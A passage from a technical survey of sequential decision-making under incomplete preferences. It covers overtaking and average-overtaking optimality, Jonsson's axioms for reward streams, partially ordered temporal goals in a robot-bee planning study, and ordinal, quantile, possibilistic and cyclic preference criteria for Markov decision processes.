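The lead of u over v is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so the overtaking criterion doesn't rank the two streams. If two policies take a₁ with different probabilities p and p′, the lead of the first over the second is p − p′ times the lead of u over v, so it also keeps changing sign. Every policy is therefore maximal from the first state, but none is optimal. Sobel's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that an optimal policy exists.

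Averaging the leads settles the matter. The table shows the first six steps for two values of c.

| Steps | Lead, c = 0.5 | Average lead, c = 0.5 | Lead, c = 1 | Average lead, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.00 |

The average lead tends to 1 − c. With c = 0.5 it tends to 0.5, so a₁ is better under average overtaking. With c = 1 it tends to 0, so the two actions are equally good, and for any larger c, a₂ is better. The discounted lead is (2 − c)δ − 2δ²/(1 + δ), which also tends to 1 − c as δ rises to 1, so 1-optimality ranks the actions the same way.

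### When the process mixes

The trouble in this example comes from a rigid two-step cycle. Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999) showed in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* that removing cycles isn't always enough. An earlier example by Brown had no cycle and no overtaking-optimal policy of any kind, but it did have a stationary policy that was best among stationary policies in a strong sense of overtaking. Nowak and Vega-Amaya constructed a process without even such a stationary policy. Their process is aperiodic, so it has no fixed cycle, and geometrically ergodic, meaning that its state probabilities approach long-run values at a geometric rate from any starting state.

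The result depends on how strictly the agent compares running totals. To see why, change the three-state process so that at each step after the first it switches between the second and third states with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays where it is. It still pays 0 for a step in the second state and 2 for a step in the third. The expected lead of a₁ after T steps is now

2/3 − c + (4/3)(−1/2)ᵀ⁻¹.

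This lead converges to 2/3 − c, so overtaking always ranks the two actions. When c = 2/3, the leads are 4/3, −2/3, 1/3, −1/6, and so on, and overtaking ranks the actions as equally good because the lead converges to 0. Suppose instead that the agent counts one stream as at least as good as another only if its running total is never behind from some step onward. The lead changes sign at every step, so the agent can't rank the two actions, and neither is optimal.

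When a finite process mixes like this under every stationary policy, one stationary policy's lead over another either converges or grows without bound. The overtaking formula then ranks every pair of stationary policies and agrees with average overtaking, so at least one policy is optimal among the stationary ones. A counterexample like Nowak and Vega-Amaya's must therefore use a stricter comparison or infinitely many states.

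### Policies that no rival overtakes

An agent could settle for a policy if no rival has a strictly higher expected total reward at every horizon beyond some point. *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan, 2017) studies this criterion. If transitions are deterministic, some stationary policy meets it from every state, as long as the rivals don't randomize.

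With random transitions, there may be no such policy. In one of their examples, the agent can wait, earning 0, or take a loan of 1, which it can do only once. After a short delay, the loan falls due with probability 1/2 at each step, and the agent then repays 1. At any distant horizon, the expected total is the probability that the agent hasn't yet repaid. Borrowing one step later doubles this probability, so waiting one more step is always better. But never borrowing gives a total of 0, which is worse than borrowing at any time.

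A small change in the definition also removes this difficulty. Under Jonsson's form of overtaking, all these policies are equally good because their expected totals all tend to 0. The two definitions can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent chooses between a constant reward of 0 and the stream (1, −1, 1, −1, …), whose running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The two streams have equal totals at every even horizon, so the alternating stream does not beat the constant one at every long horizon, and the constant stream satisfies Flesch and colleagues' definition. Under Jonsson's definition, the alternating stream is strictly better because it is never behind and repeatedly goes ahead.

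### Why the averaged criteria work

A finite process always has an optimal deterministic stationary policy under either average overtaking or 1-optimality. The argument for 1-optimality is short. For each discount factor below 1, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state. Since there are finitely many such policies, one of them, π\*, is optimal for discount factors arbitrarily close to 1. A stationary policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, so the ranking of two policies by value can change only finitely many times as the discount factor increases. For discount factors above the last change, π\* is at least as good as every other deterministic stationary policy, and therefore at least as good as any policy.

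A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is also 1-optimal, because its discounted value is at least that of any other policy when the discount factor is near 1. The converse fails in the three-state example with c = 1. There, the discounted value of a₁ exceeds that of the other action by δ(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is positive for every δ between 0 and 1 but tends to 0 as δ tends to 1, so both actions are 1-optimal but only a₁ is Blackwell optimal.

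Denardo and Miller proved Veinott's conjecture that an optimal stationary policy exists under average overtaking. Lippman (1969) showed in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming* that in finite processes a policy is 1-optimal exactly when it is optimal under average overtaking. In infinite processes, a policy that is optimal under average overtaking is still 1-optimal, but the converse can fail. The average of the leads is a Cesàro mean, and the discounted lead is an Abel mean. In *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang construct sequences for which the limits of these two means differ, and apply them to decision processes.

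### Jonsson's axioms

These results show that two particular criteria work. Jonsson asks which preferences over reward streams lead to the same choices. The agent has a preorder ≽, possibly incomplete, on all bounded streams. Its policies are deterministic and may depend on the current state and the step number. The notation (c, u) denotes the stream that starts with c and continues with u, and u[n] denotes the stream that agrees with u for n steps and is 0 afterwards.

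| Axiom | Formal condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | If uₜ ≥ vₜ for all t and uₜ > vₜ for some t, then u ≻ v. | Raising any reward is an improvement. |
| A2 | If swapping two entries of v gives u, then u ∼ v. | The timing of a reward doesn't matter. |
| A3 | If u[n] ≻ v[n] for all n from some point on, then u ≽ v. | A stream that is better at every long horizon is at least as good overall. |
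| A4 | (c, u) ≽ (c, v) exactly when u ≽ v. | Putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking. |
| A5 | If u ≽ v, then u + α ≽ v + α for every bounded stream α. | Adding the same stream to both sides doesn't change the ranking. |

The overtaking, average overtaking and 1-optimality criteria satisfy all five conditions. The average-reward criterion violates A1, because improving a single reward does not change the long-run average, and discounting violates A2. A4 is a two-way version of the monotonicity condition for backward induction.

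A2 and A5 together imply that moving a reward from one step to another leaves a stream equally good. By A2, a reward of 1 at step 3 and nothing else is as good as a reward of 1 at step 8 and nothing else. By A5, this remains true when we add any other stream to both. So two streams that differ at only finitely many steps are equally good if their totals over those steps are equal. If the totals differ, the stream with the higher total is better by A1.

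### What the axioms rule out

Jonsson's Theorem 1 concerns any preorder that satisfies A1–A5. **If a policy is optimal among deterministic stationary policies under such a preorder, it is also optimal among them under average overtaking.**

The three-state example shows the main idea. The stream for a₂ is the stream for a₁ delayed by one step, with c paid in the meantime, so v = (c, u). Suppose c = 0.5 and the agent considers (0.5, u) at least as good as u. By A4, (0.5, 0.5, u) is then at least as good as (0.5, u), and by transitivity it is at least as good as u. But

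(0.5, 0.5, u) = (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0, 2, …) and u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …)

agree from the third step on, and u has a total of 2 over the first two steps against 1. So u is strictly better, which is a contradiction. The agent therefore can't consider a₂ at least as good as a₁ when c is below 1. By the same argument, it can't consider a₁ at least as good as a₂ when c is above 1.

The general proof extends this argument to any two deterministic stationary policies. Let u and v be their streams from the same state. In a finite process, each stream is the sum of a periodic stream and one whose entries shrink geometrically to zero, so each has a long-run average.

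1. *Streams with different averages.* If u has the higher average, its lead over v grows without bound. Lower u's first reward by 1. The new stream is still ahead at every long horizon, so by A3 it is at least as good as v. By A1, u itself is strictly better than v. Average overtaking also prefers u.
2. *Turning a comparison into a delay.* If the averages are equal, the leads stay bounded. Let σ be the stream of leads, whose entry at step T is σ_T(u − v). Each entry of u − v is the difference between two successive leads, so u − v = σ − (0, σ). By A5, u ≽ v exactly when σ ≽ (0, σ).
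3. *Repeating the delay.* The stream σ is the sum of a periodic and a convergent one, so it has an average σ̄. This is the number that average overtaking compares with 0. Suppose that u ≽ v but σ̄ is negative. By step 2, σ ≽ (0, σ), and repeated use of A4 shows that σ is at least as good as σ delayed by n steps, for any n.
4. *The contradiction.* At any horizon past n, the total of σ exceeds the total of the delayed stream by the sum of σ's last n entries. If n is large enough, this sum is always below −1. So the delayed stream is more than 1 ahead, and the argument in step 1 makes it strictly better than σ. This contradicts step 3, so σ̄ can't be negative.

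So whenever u ≽ v, average overtaking also ranks u at least as high as v. A policy that is optimal under ≽ therefore ranks at least as high under average overtaking as every deterministic stationary policy, from every state.

Jonsson shows that the theorem fails without A1, A2, A4 or A5. For example, an agent might compare running totals only at even horizons, which violates A4. In the three-state process with c = 0.5, this agent always sees a₂ ahead by 0.5 and chooses it, although a₁ is better under average overtaking. Jonsson couldn't find a counterexample for A3, so the theorem might hold without it.

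The theorem doesn't ensure that an optimal policy exists. It restricts which preferences the agent may have but doesn't require the agent to have any. The overtaking criterion, for example, satisfies all five axioms but leaves a₁ and a₂ unranked.

### Two ways to close the gap

Theorem 2 closes the gap by assuming the missing comparisons. It adds two axioms.

- **A6:** for any two streams u and v that stationary policies generate, u ≽ v or v ≽ u.
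- **A7:** for every u, the set of streams v with u ≽ v is closed. Under the distance Jonsson suggests, two streams are close when their entries differ by a small amount in total.

Under A1–A7, ≽ agrees with average overtaking on all streams from deterministic stationary policies. If average overtaking ranks u strictly above v, the proof of Theorem 1 rules out v ≽ u, so A6 leaves only u ≻ v. If average overtaking ranks them equally, raising u's first reward by any ε > 0 makes u strictly better than v. By A7, weak preference still holds in the limit as ε goes to zero, so u ≽ v, and by symmetry v ≽ u.

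Jonsson concedes that necessity motivates A6 and A7, not any normative or economic reason. Theorem 3 replaces them with the compensation principle.

- **A8:** if u has a long-run average ū, then (ū, u) ∼ u.

In other words, the agent is willing to wait one step for a stream if it receives the stream's average in the meantime. In the three-state example, u has an average of 1, so a₁ and a₂ are equally good when c = 1. By A1, a₁ is better when c < 1 and a₂ is better when c > 1, so the agent can now compare the two actions for every c.

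**Under A1, A5 and A8 alone, ≽ agrees with average overtaking on streams from deterministic stationary policies (Theorem 3).** When two streams have equal averages, their leads σ have an average σ̄. By A8, σ ∼ (σ̄, σ), and by A1, (σ̄, σ) is at least as good as (0, σ) exactly when σ̄ ≥ 0. Step 2 of the earlier proof then gives u ≽ v exactly when σ̄ ≥ 0. If u has the higher average, we can subtract a constant from its rewards after some late step, so that its average equals v's but its lead stays positive. By A1, u is strictly better than this lowered stream, which is at least as good as v.

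Theorem 3 thus derives the comparability that Theorem 2 assumes, but A8 itself assumes many comparisons. An agent that ranks streams by overtaking violates A8, since no value of c makes it indifferent between u and (c, u) in the example. At c = 0 it strictly prefers u, at c = 2 it strictly prefers (2, u), and in between it can't compare them. However, the repeated-delay argument shows that under A1–A5, if the agent is indifferent to delaying a stationary policy's stream by one step in exchange for a reward c, then c must equal the stream's average. For these streams, A8 therefore adds only that such a c exists.

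Both theorems guarantee a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal among deterministic stationary policies. Jonsson notes that the results extend easily to randomized stationary policies. The theorems alone do not cover policies that change with the step number.

### Rivals that use the clock

A policy that switches rules in ever longer blocks can produce leads with no average, so A8 may not apply to it. Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between waiting for a reward of 0 and taking a pair of rewards, 1 and then −1, over two steps. Always taking the pair gives running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …. A second policy could alternate between blocks of taking the pair and blocks of waiting, with each block ten times as long as the last. The first policy's lead over the second is 0 throughout the blocks where both take the pair and alternates between 1 and 0 in the blocks where the second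 waits, so the running average of the lead does not converge.

Jonsson's Theorem 4 covers such cases with a stronger compensation principle, A8′. Let ū\* be the upper limit of u's running averages. A8′ requires (ū\*, u) ≽ u whenever ū\* is finite, and u ≽ (0, u) whenever the running averages grow without bound. A1′ and A5′ extend A1 and A5 to unbounded streams. Under A1′, A5′ and A8′, any policy that is optimal under average overtaking is optimal among all policies under ≽. The theorem makes no assumptions about the state and action spaces.

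The proof again uses delays. Applying A8′ to −u and then A5′ gives u ≽ (m, u) when m, the lower limit of u's running averages, is finite. If u comes from a policy that is optimal under average overtaking and v from a rival, the running averages of the leads σ have a lower limit m ≥ 0. When m is finite, σ ≽ (m, σ) ≽ (0, σ), so u ≽ v. When m is infinite, the other part of A8′ gives the same result.

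By Denardo and Miller's theorem, every finite process has a stationary policy that is optimal under average overtaking. Together, the two results show that **under A1′, A5′ and A8′, every finite process has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal even against policies that use the step number.** This doesn't require ≽ to be complete. In the example with blocks, the lower limit of the average lead is positive, so always taking the pair is at least as good as the rival.

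Jonsson left open whether Theorem 1 still holds in finite processes when the comparison includes nonstationary policies, that is, whether a policy that is optimal among all policies under A1–A5 must also be optimal among all policies under average overtaking. There appears to be no published answer as of December 2026, but the results above imply that the answer is yes for stationary policies. By Theorem 1, a stationary policy that is optimal under A1–A5 is at least as good, under average overtaking, as every deterministic stationary policy. One of these is at least as good as every policy, so by transitivity the original policy is too. The question therefore remains open only for optimal policies that change with the step number.

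### The cost of comparing everything

A6 requires comparisons only between streams from stationary policies. Requiring ≽ to rank every pair of streams would eliminate missing comparisons, but ≽ would then have no explicit description. Lauwers (2010) proved this in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* for any preorder satisfying A1 and A2, even when the streams contain only 0s and 1s.

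Lauwers shows that any such complete ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has one infinite subset in the collection and another outside it. Proving that non-Ramsey sets exist requires the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

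Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying A1 and A2 do exist if we accept the axiom of choice. Greinecker and Nielsen give a version of the proof in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025). They treat two streams as equally good if rearranging finitely many entries turns one into the other. They then rank one group of equally good streams above another if some stream in the first is at least as high at every step as some stream in the second. This leaves many pairs of groups unranked, so they use Szpilrajn's theorem to extend the ranking to all groups. This is similar to filling the gaps in a preference over finitely many lotteries, but here there are too many gaps to fill one at a time.

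If we draw two streams at random, with every entry uniform between 0 and 1, this ranking places one strictly above the other with probability 1. But such a ranking is of little practical use. Greinecker and Nielsen cite proofs that it can't be continuous under uniform convergence and that no utility function can represent it.

Weakening A1 helps only in some cases. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) requires an improvement to count only if it occurs on a set of steps whose long-run share is 1. An explicit complete ranking then exists exactly when the rewards can take only finitely many values. But this weakening gives up the sensitivity to single rewards that A1 was meant to protect. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) finds that, under another weakening of A1, complete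 rankings again have no explicit description if the possible rewards include a set ordered like the integers.

An optimal policy can exist even when some reward streams are not ranked against each other. Suppose a process has one state and the agent can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. Its policies generate every stream of 0s and 1s, so by Lauwers's theorem any explicit ranking that satisfies A1 and A2 must leave some pairs of streams unranked. Yet always choosing 1 is optimal by A1 alone. A complete ranking also does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The weightings of steps that Flesch and colleagues studied rank every pair of streams, but under some of these weightings a three-state process has no optimal policy.

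### Only expected rewards count

Jonsson's agent ignores risk, but risk can matter even when every policy has the same expected stream. In an example from Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan, the agent can at any time wait and receive 0 or make a fair bet that wins or loses 1. Every policy has an expected reward of 0 at every step, so all are optimal under any preorder on expected streams.

An agent that compares the totals it actually receives would see large differences between policies. It could bet until it is 10 ahead and then stop. A fair random walk eventually reaches every whole number with probability 1, so the agent is certain to finish 10 ahead, although it may lose a lot first. Stopping at 11 is better than stopping at 10, and any such target can be improved on by a higher one. If the agent prefers one policy to another when its realized total is certain to be higher from some step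 on, no policy is even maximal.

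## Preferences over distributions of outcomes and over goals reached in time

An agent may care about how a process ends but be able to rank only some of the possible outcomes. Each policy produces a probability distribution over these outcomes, so to compare policies, the agent has to compare distributions over outcomes it has only partly ranked.

### From outcomes to policies

Suppose a process ends in goal A, goal B, or failure (C). The agent prefers both A and B to C, but it can't compare A with B.

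A set of outcomes is upward-closed if it contains every outcome that is at least as good as some outcome in the set. Here the upward-closed sets are the empty set, {A}, {B}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. The set {A, C} is not upward-closed, because it contains C but not B, which is better than C.

Under the strong stochastic order, one policy is at least as good as another if it gives every upward-closed set at least as high a probability. The empty set always has probability 0 and the full set always has probability 1, so the comparison depends only on the other three upward-closed sets.

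| Set | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| {B} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| {A, B} | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Policy 1 is strictly better than policy 2 because it replaces some failures with A. Policies 1 and 3 are incomparable because policy 3 fails less often but also reaches A less often, and the agent has no rate at which it would trade A for B.

Equivalently, one policy is at least as good as another under this order exactly when every utility function that respects the ranking of outcomes gives it at least as high an expected value. This holds because the expected value of any such utility is a constant plus positive multiples of the probabilities of upward-closed sets. For example, if the utility is 0 for C, 1 for A and 3 for B, its expected value is the probability of {A, B} plus twice the probability of {B}. The equivalence implies that the order satisfies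 full independence. Stochastic dominance between distributions of returns is the special case in which the ranking of outcomes is complete.

An optimal policy must maximize the probability of every upward-closed set simultaneously. As with the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), no policy does this if the agent must choose between reaching A for certain and reaching B for certain.

### Three stochastic orders

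*Preference-based probabilistic planning with partially-ordered temporal goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2026) uses three stochastic orders to turn a ranking of goals into a ranking of policies. A 2024 version, *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, defines these orders. Each order compares two policies by the probabilities they give to certain sets of outcomes. The strong order uses every upward-closed set. The weak order uses only sets that consist of an outcome x and everything better than x. The weak\* order uses only sets that consist of every outcome except x and those worse than x.

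With only the outcomes A, B and C, all three orders agree, because the probability of {A, B} is the sum of the probabilities of A and B. The orders can disagree if we add an outcome T that is better than both A and B. The next table restates an example from Rahmani and colleagues, with a cautious policy that never reaches T and a bold one that often fails.

| Set | Cautious | Bold | Orders that check it |
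|---|---|---|---|
| {T} | 0 | 0.3 | strong, weak |
| {T, A} | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three |
| {T, B} | 0.3 | 0.3 | all three |
| {T, A, B} | 0.8 | 0.5 | strong, weak\* |

The bold policy is strictly better under the weak order, the cautious policy is strictly better under weak\*, and the two are incomparable under the strong order. Moving from the cautious policy to the bold one replaces a 0.3 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of B with a 0.3 chance of T and a 0.3 chance of C. This raises expected utility exactly when u(T) + u(C) > u(A) + u(B). The weak order is defined by utilities that all satisfy u(T) + u(C) ≥ u(A) + u(B), and weak\* by utilities that all satisfy u(T) + u(C) ≤ u(A) + u(B).

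Rahmani and colleagues present the weak and weak\* orders as less conservative than the strong one. These two orders rank more policies, but each adds an attitude to risk that the ranking of outcomes doesn't contain.

### Goals stated in temporal logic

Some goals depend on the order of events. In the running example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids in a garden. Its owner, Bob, distinguishes four outcomes:

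- p₁: the bee pollinates tulips first and then at least one other type;
- p₂: it pollinates at least two types, starting with daisies or orchids;
- p₃: it pollinates only tulips;
- p₄: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

Bob likes p₁ best and p₄ least, and he can't compare p₂ with p₃. This ranking has the same structure as the one with T, A, B and C.

The final state of the garden may not show which flower came first, so it may not distinguish p₁ from p₂. Rahmani and colleagues reduce the problem to one with several rewards.

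1. Write each goal as a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a language with operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The formula for p₃ requires that the bee pollinate no daisies or orchids until it pollinates tulips, and none from then on.
2. Turn each formula into a finite automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that changes state according to what happens at each step. Its state at the end determines whether the history satisfies the formula.
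3. Run all the automata side by side as one combined automaton, and rank its states by the goals they satisfy.
4. Form the product process, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a process state s and an automaton state q. An action moves s with the original probabilities, and the new process state determines how q changes.
5. Choose a stochastic order. For each set of outcomes that it checks, add one reward, which is 1 if the process ends in that set and 0 otherwise.

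The expected value of each reward is the probability of the corresponding set. A Pareto-maximal policy in the product therefore gives a policy that is maximal under the chosen stochastic order. For Bob's garden, the weak order produces three rewards, for {p₁}, {p₁, p₂} and {p₁, p₃}. The strong order adds a fourth, for {p₁, p₂, p₃}. A 2022 version, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, used only the weak order and required the user to supply an automaton.

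The third step needs a rule for histories that satisfy several goals. Rahmani and colleagues keep only the most preferred goals that each history satisfies. One history is then at least as good as another if each goal kept for the first is at least as good as some goal kept for the second. Oddly, if A and B are incomparable, this rule makes a history that achieves only A strictly better than one that achieves both. The first history's only goal, A, is at least as good as the A kept for the second, but the second history's B is not at least as good as A. Hamel's comparison of menus would favor achieving both. A user can avoid the problem by adding "both A and B" as a separate goal above the other two. The problem doesn't arise in the garden, where every history satisfies exactly one of the four goals.

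### Where the memory goes

A policy that is stationary in the product process may need memory in the original one. Suppose a robot starts between a tulip bed and a daisy bed and chooses one to visit. After each visit, the process ends with probability 0.1, and otherwise the robot returns to the middle. The goal is to visit the tulips first and the daisies later.

The automaton records whether the robot has visited the tulips. In the product, "middle, tulips not yet visited" and "middle, tulips visited" are different states, so a deterministic stationary policy can go left in the first and right in the second. This policy succeeds with probability 0.9.

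In the original process, these two are the same state. A deterministic stationary policy always visits the same bed and never succeeds. The best randomized stationary policy goes left with probability 0.76 and succeeds only 52% of the time. The robot needs to remember one fact about the past, which the automaton state records. This is the same fix as adding an earlier light's color to the state so that an agent can press the matching button.

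The memory is finite but can be large, because the combined automaton can have as many states as the state counts for the separate formulas multiplied together. Bob's four formulas need only six combined states. In the garden study, the original process has 10,460 states and the product process has 36,649.

### The garden study

The 2026 version applies the method to two case studies motivated by robot motion planning. The 2024 version describes the garden study in detail. In that study, a bee has enough charge for 12 steps, can't pollinate in the rain, and must hide whenever a roaming bird is in the same cell. The bee always moves in its chosen direction in the first scenario, but in the second it does so with probability 0.7 and may otherwise drift sideways.

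For each stochastic order, the study drew 1,000 random sets of weights and, for each set, found a policy that maximizes the weighted sum of the rewards. No policy in a sample dominated another, as the theory predicts. Three of the policies for the weak order in the first scenario show how much such policies can differ.

| Weights on {p₁}, {p₁, p₂}, {p₁, p₃} | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
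| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 0.134, 0.519, 0.347 | 0.173 | 0.465 | 0.354 | 0.008 |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |

The first two sets of weights are close, but the probability of p₂ is 0.806 under one policy and 0.465 under the other. Bob's ranking gives no reason to choose between these policies, so the choice depends on weights he never stated. No weights raise the probability of p₁ above about 0.24, because reaching it takes at least 12 steps and leaves no time to wait for the rain or the bird.

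In the second scenario, the study compared the three orders using equal weights.

| Order | Implied utilities of p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Strong | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weak\* | 1, 2/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The pattern follows from the implied utilities, where an outcome's utility is the total weight of the sets that contain it. The weak order gives the middle outcomes the lowest utility, so p₁ is worth more risk. In the first scenario, all three orders led to the same probabilities, including 0.699 for p₃ and 0.241 for p₁.

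### Whether the robot must randomize

An agent that only needs a maximal policy doesn't have to randomize, because the weighting argument for discounted rewards also works here. Rahmani and colleagues assume that every policy reaches the end with probability 1. In a finite process, the chance that the process is still running after n steps then shrinks geometrically, which has the same effect as discounting. So some deterministic policy that is stationary in the product is maximal from every product state. The policies in the garden study are all of this kind.

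Randomizing can still help an agent that wants a particular balance between incomparable goals, as it can with several discounted rewards. Rahmani and colleagues therefore consider randomized policies when they describe the full set of maximal values.

### Ordinal rewards and reference points

An agent can compare distributions even if the process never ends. In Weng's model, an agent that knows only how the rewards are ordered by preference counts how often it receives each one, with later steps discounted, and divides by the total to get each reward's share.

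For the machine with γ = 1/2, "always hard" gives the reward for running hard 80% of the time and the reward for repair 20% of the time. "Always gentle" gives the middle reward 100% of the time. Neither distribution dominates the other, which is why the order of the rewards alone couldn't rank the policies and the agent needs a further rule.

One rule uses a reference point, which is a fixed distribution of rewards. The agent scores a policy by the probability that a reward drawn from the policy's shares is at least as good as one drawn independently from the reference. Weng's *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) writes this score as

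Σ fᵢFᵢ,

where fᵢ is the policy's share of reward i and Fᵢ is the reference's share of rewards no better than i. The numbers Fᵢ don't depend on the policy, so they serve as ordinary numerical rewards. By the standard theorem, some deterministic stationary policy is then optimal from every state.

The choice of reference can decide the result.

| Reference | Numbers for hard, gentle, repair | Score of "always hard" | Score of "always gentle" |
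|---|---|---|---|
| The shares of "always gentle" | 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The shares of "always hard" | 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Each reward equally likely | 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Here each policy is preferred when its own shares are the reference. The last row is equivalent to assigning equally spaced numbers to the rewards. Weng concedes that choosing a reference may be as hard as choosing numbers, although a familiar history or an existing policy may provide a natural reference.

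The 2011 paper also shows that the reference-point rule is more general than it looks. Suppose the agent's ranking of reward counts is complete, adding the same reward to both sides of a comparison never changes it, and enough repetitions of any advantage can outweigh any disadvantage. Weng proves that some numerical rewards then represent the ranking. If the ranking also respects the order of the rewards and treats one of them as neutral, a version of the reference-point rule represents it.

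### Quantiles

Comparing policies by a quantile requires only a ranking of the rewards, not numerical values. For a fraction τ, the lower quantile of a policy is the lowest reward r such that at least a share τ of the policy's rewards are no better than r. With τ = 1/2, this is the lower median, which is the top reward for "always hard" and the middle one for "always gentle", so running hard is better. With τ = 0.1, the quantile of "always hard" is the repair reward, so running gently is better.

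Weng proves that, for any given initial state, some deterministic stationary policy has the highest quantile. Let r be the highest quantile that any deterministic stationary policy attains from that state. Under each of these policies, at least a share τ of rewards are no better than r. Any other policy's shares are a weighted average of theirs, as with any expected discounted rewards from a fixed initial state. At least a share τ of its rewards are therefore also no better than r, so its quantile can't be higher than r.

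The best policy may depend on the initial state, because quantiles violate independence. In an example from Weng, the agent makes a choice in state s. Another state, s₀, leads to s with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a part of the process the agent cannot influence.

| Distribution | Low | Middle | High | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option, starting from s | 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 | high |
| Second option, starting from s | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | middle |
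| The other part of the process | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | low |
| First option, starting from s₀ | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.26 | low |
| Second option, starting from s₀ | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | middle |

The first option is better from s and the second is better from s₀. (The last two rows leave out the reward for the first step, which makes little difference if the discount factor is close enough to 1.) Randomizing doesn't resolve the conflict, because to get the best median the agent must take the first option more than about 96% of the time if it starts in s, and less than about 20% of the time if it starts in s₀. So no stationary policy is optimal from both states.

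The existence theorem applies to quantiles of reward shares, but an agent that maximizes a quantile of its total reward may need to remember what it has already received. For example, suppose an agent receives 0 or 2 with equal probability and then chooses between a certain 1 and a fair gamble between 0 and 3. If it takes the certain 1 after receiving 2 and gambles after receiving 0, its total is 3 with probability 3/4, so its median is 3. If its choice can't depend on the first reward, its total is at least 3 with probability exactly 1/2, even if it randomizes, so its lower median is at most 2.

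### Possibility instead of probability

Likelihood can also be ordinal. In *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes*, Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018) grade transitions by how possible they are and states by how satisfactory they are, both on a single ordered scale from 0 to 1. An optimistic agent grades each history by the lowest number along it, and a policy by its best history. A pessimistic agent looks instead for bad histories that are too plausible to ignore.

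Taking minimums and maximums preserves order, so an equation like Bellman's still works, and value iteration finds an optimal stationary policy. However, a better continuation may not make the whole plan strictly better. In one example, a rich but unknown founder, with satisfaction 0.5, can save or advertise. Saving probably changes nothing, but the founder could become poor, with satisfaction 0.3. Advertising makes the founder famous, with satisfaction 0.7. Over two steps, both policies get an optimistic grade of 0.5, because every history includes the starting state, with its satisfaction of 0.5. This loss of information is called the drowning effect.

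Ben Amor and colleagues solve this problem with a lexicographic comparison. We sort the numbers in each history from lowest to highest and compare the best histories of the two policies one number at a time. If these are tied, we compare the second-best histories, and so on. The best history has the numbers 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 under saving and 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 1, 1 under advertising, so advertising is preferred because its second number is higher. They also give versions of value iteration and policy iteration for this comparison.

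### Preferences that go in circles

Weng's reference-point rule compares each policy with the same fixed distribution. It might seem simpler to compare two policies directly and prefer the one that gives the better reward more often. Weng shows that this can produce a cycle. Suppose there are five rewards, with 5 the best, and three options:

- X gives reward 4 with probability 0.51 and reward 1 otherwise.
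- Y always gives reward 3.
- Z gives reward 5 with probability 0.49 and reward 2 otherwise.

X beats Y 51% of the time, Y beats Z 51% of the time, and Z beats X 74% of the time. This relation ranks every pair, but each option is beaten by another, so the relation isn't transitive and is not a preorder.

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) shows what still holds when preferences need not be transitive. Its model, the Markov decision contest, replaces rewards with a preference margin M(z, z′), which measures how strongly the agent prefers one state-action pair, z, to another, z′. Swapping z and z′ changes only the margin's sign. The agent compares two policies by the expected margin between state-action pairs drawn according to each policy's long-run frequencies. A policy is optimal if its expected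 margin is at least 0 against every history-dependent policy whose long-run frequencies exist.

Such margins arise naturally. An agent that compares options on three features and prefers whichever is better on two of them can have cyclic preferences. A group that decides by majority vote can too, even if each member's preferences are transitive.

The main theorem concerns unichain processes, in which every deterministic stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, wherever it starts. **Every finite unichain contest has an optimal stationary policy, though it may be randomized.** The proof treats the comparison as a game in which two players each choose a policy.

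1. In a unichain process, the attainable tables of long-run frequencies form a closed convex set, and stationary randomized policies attain all of them. Memory therefore adds nothing.
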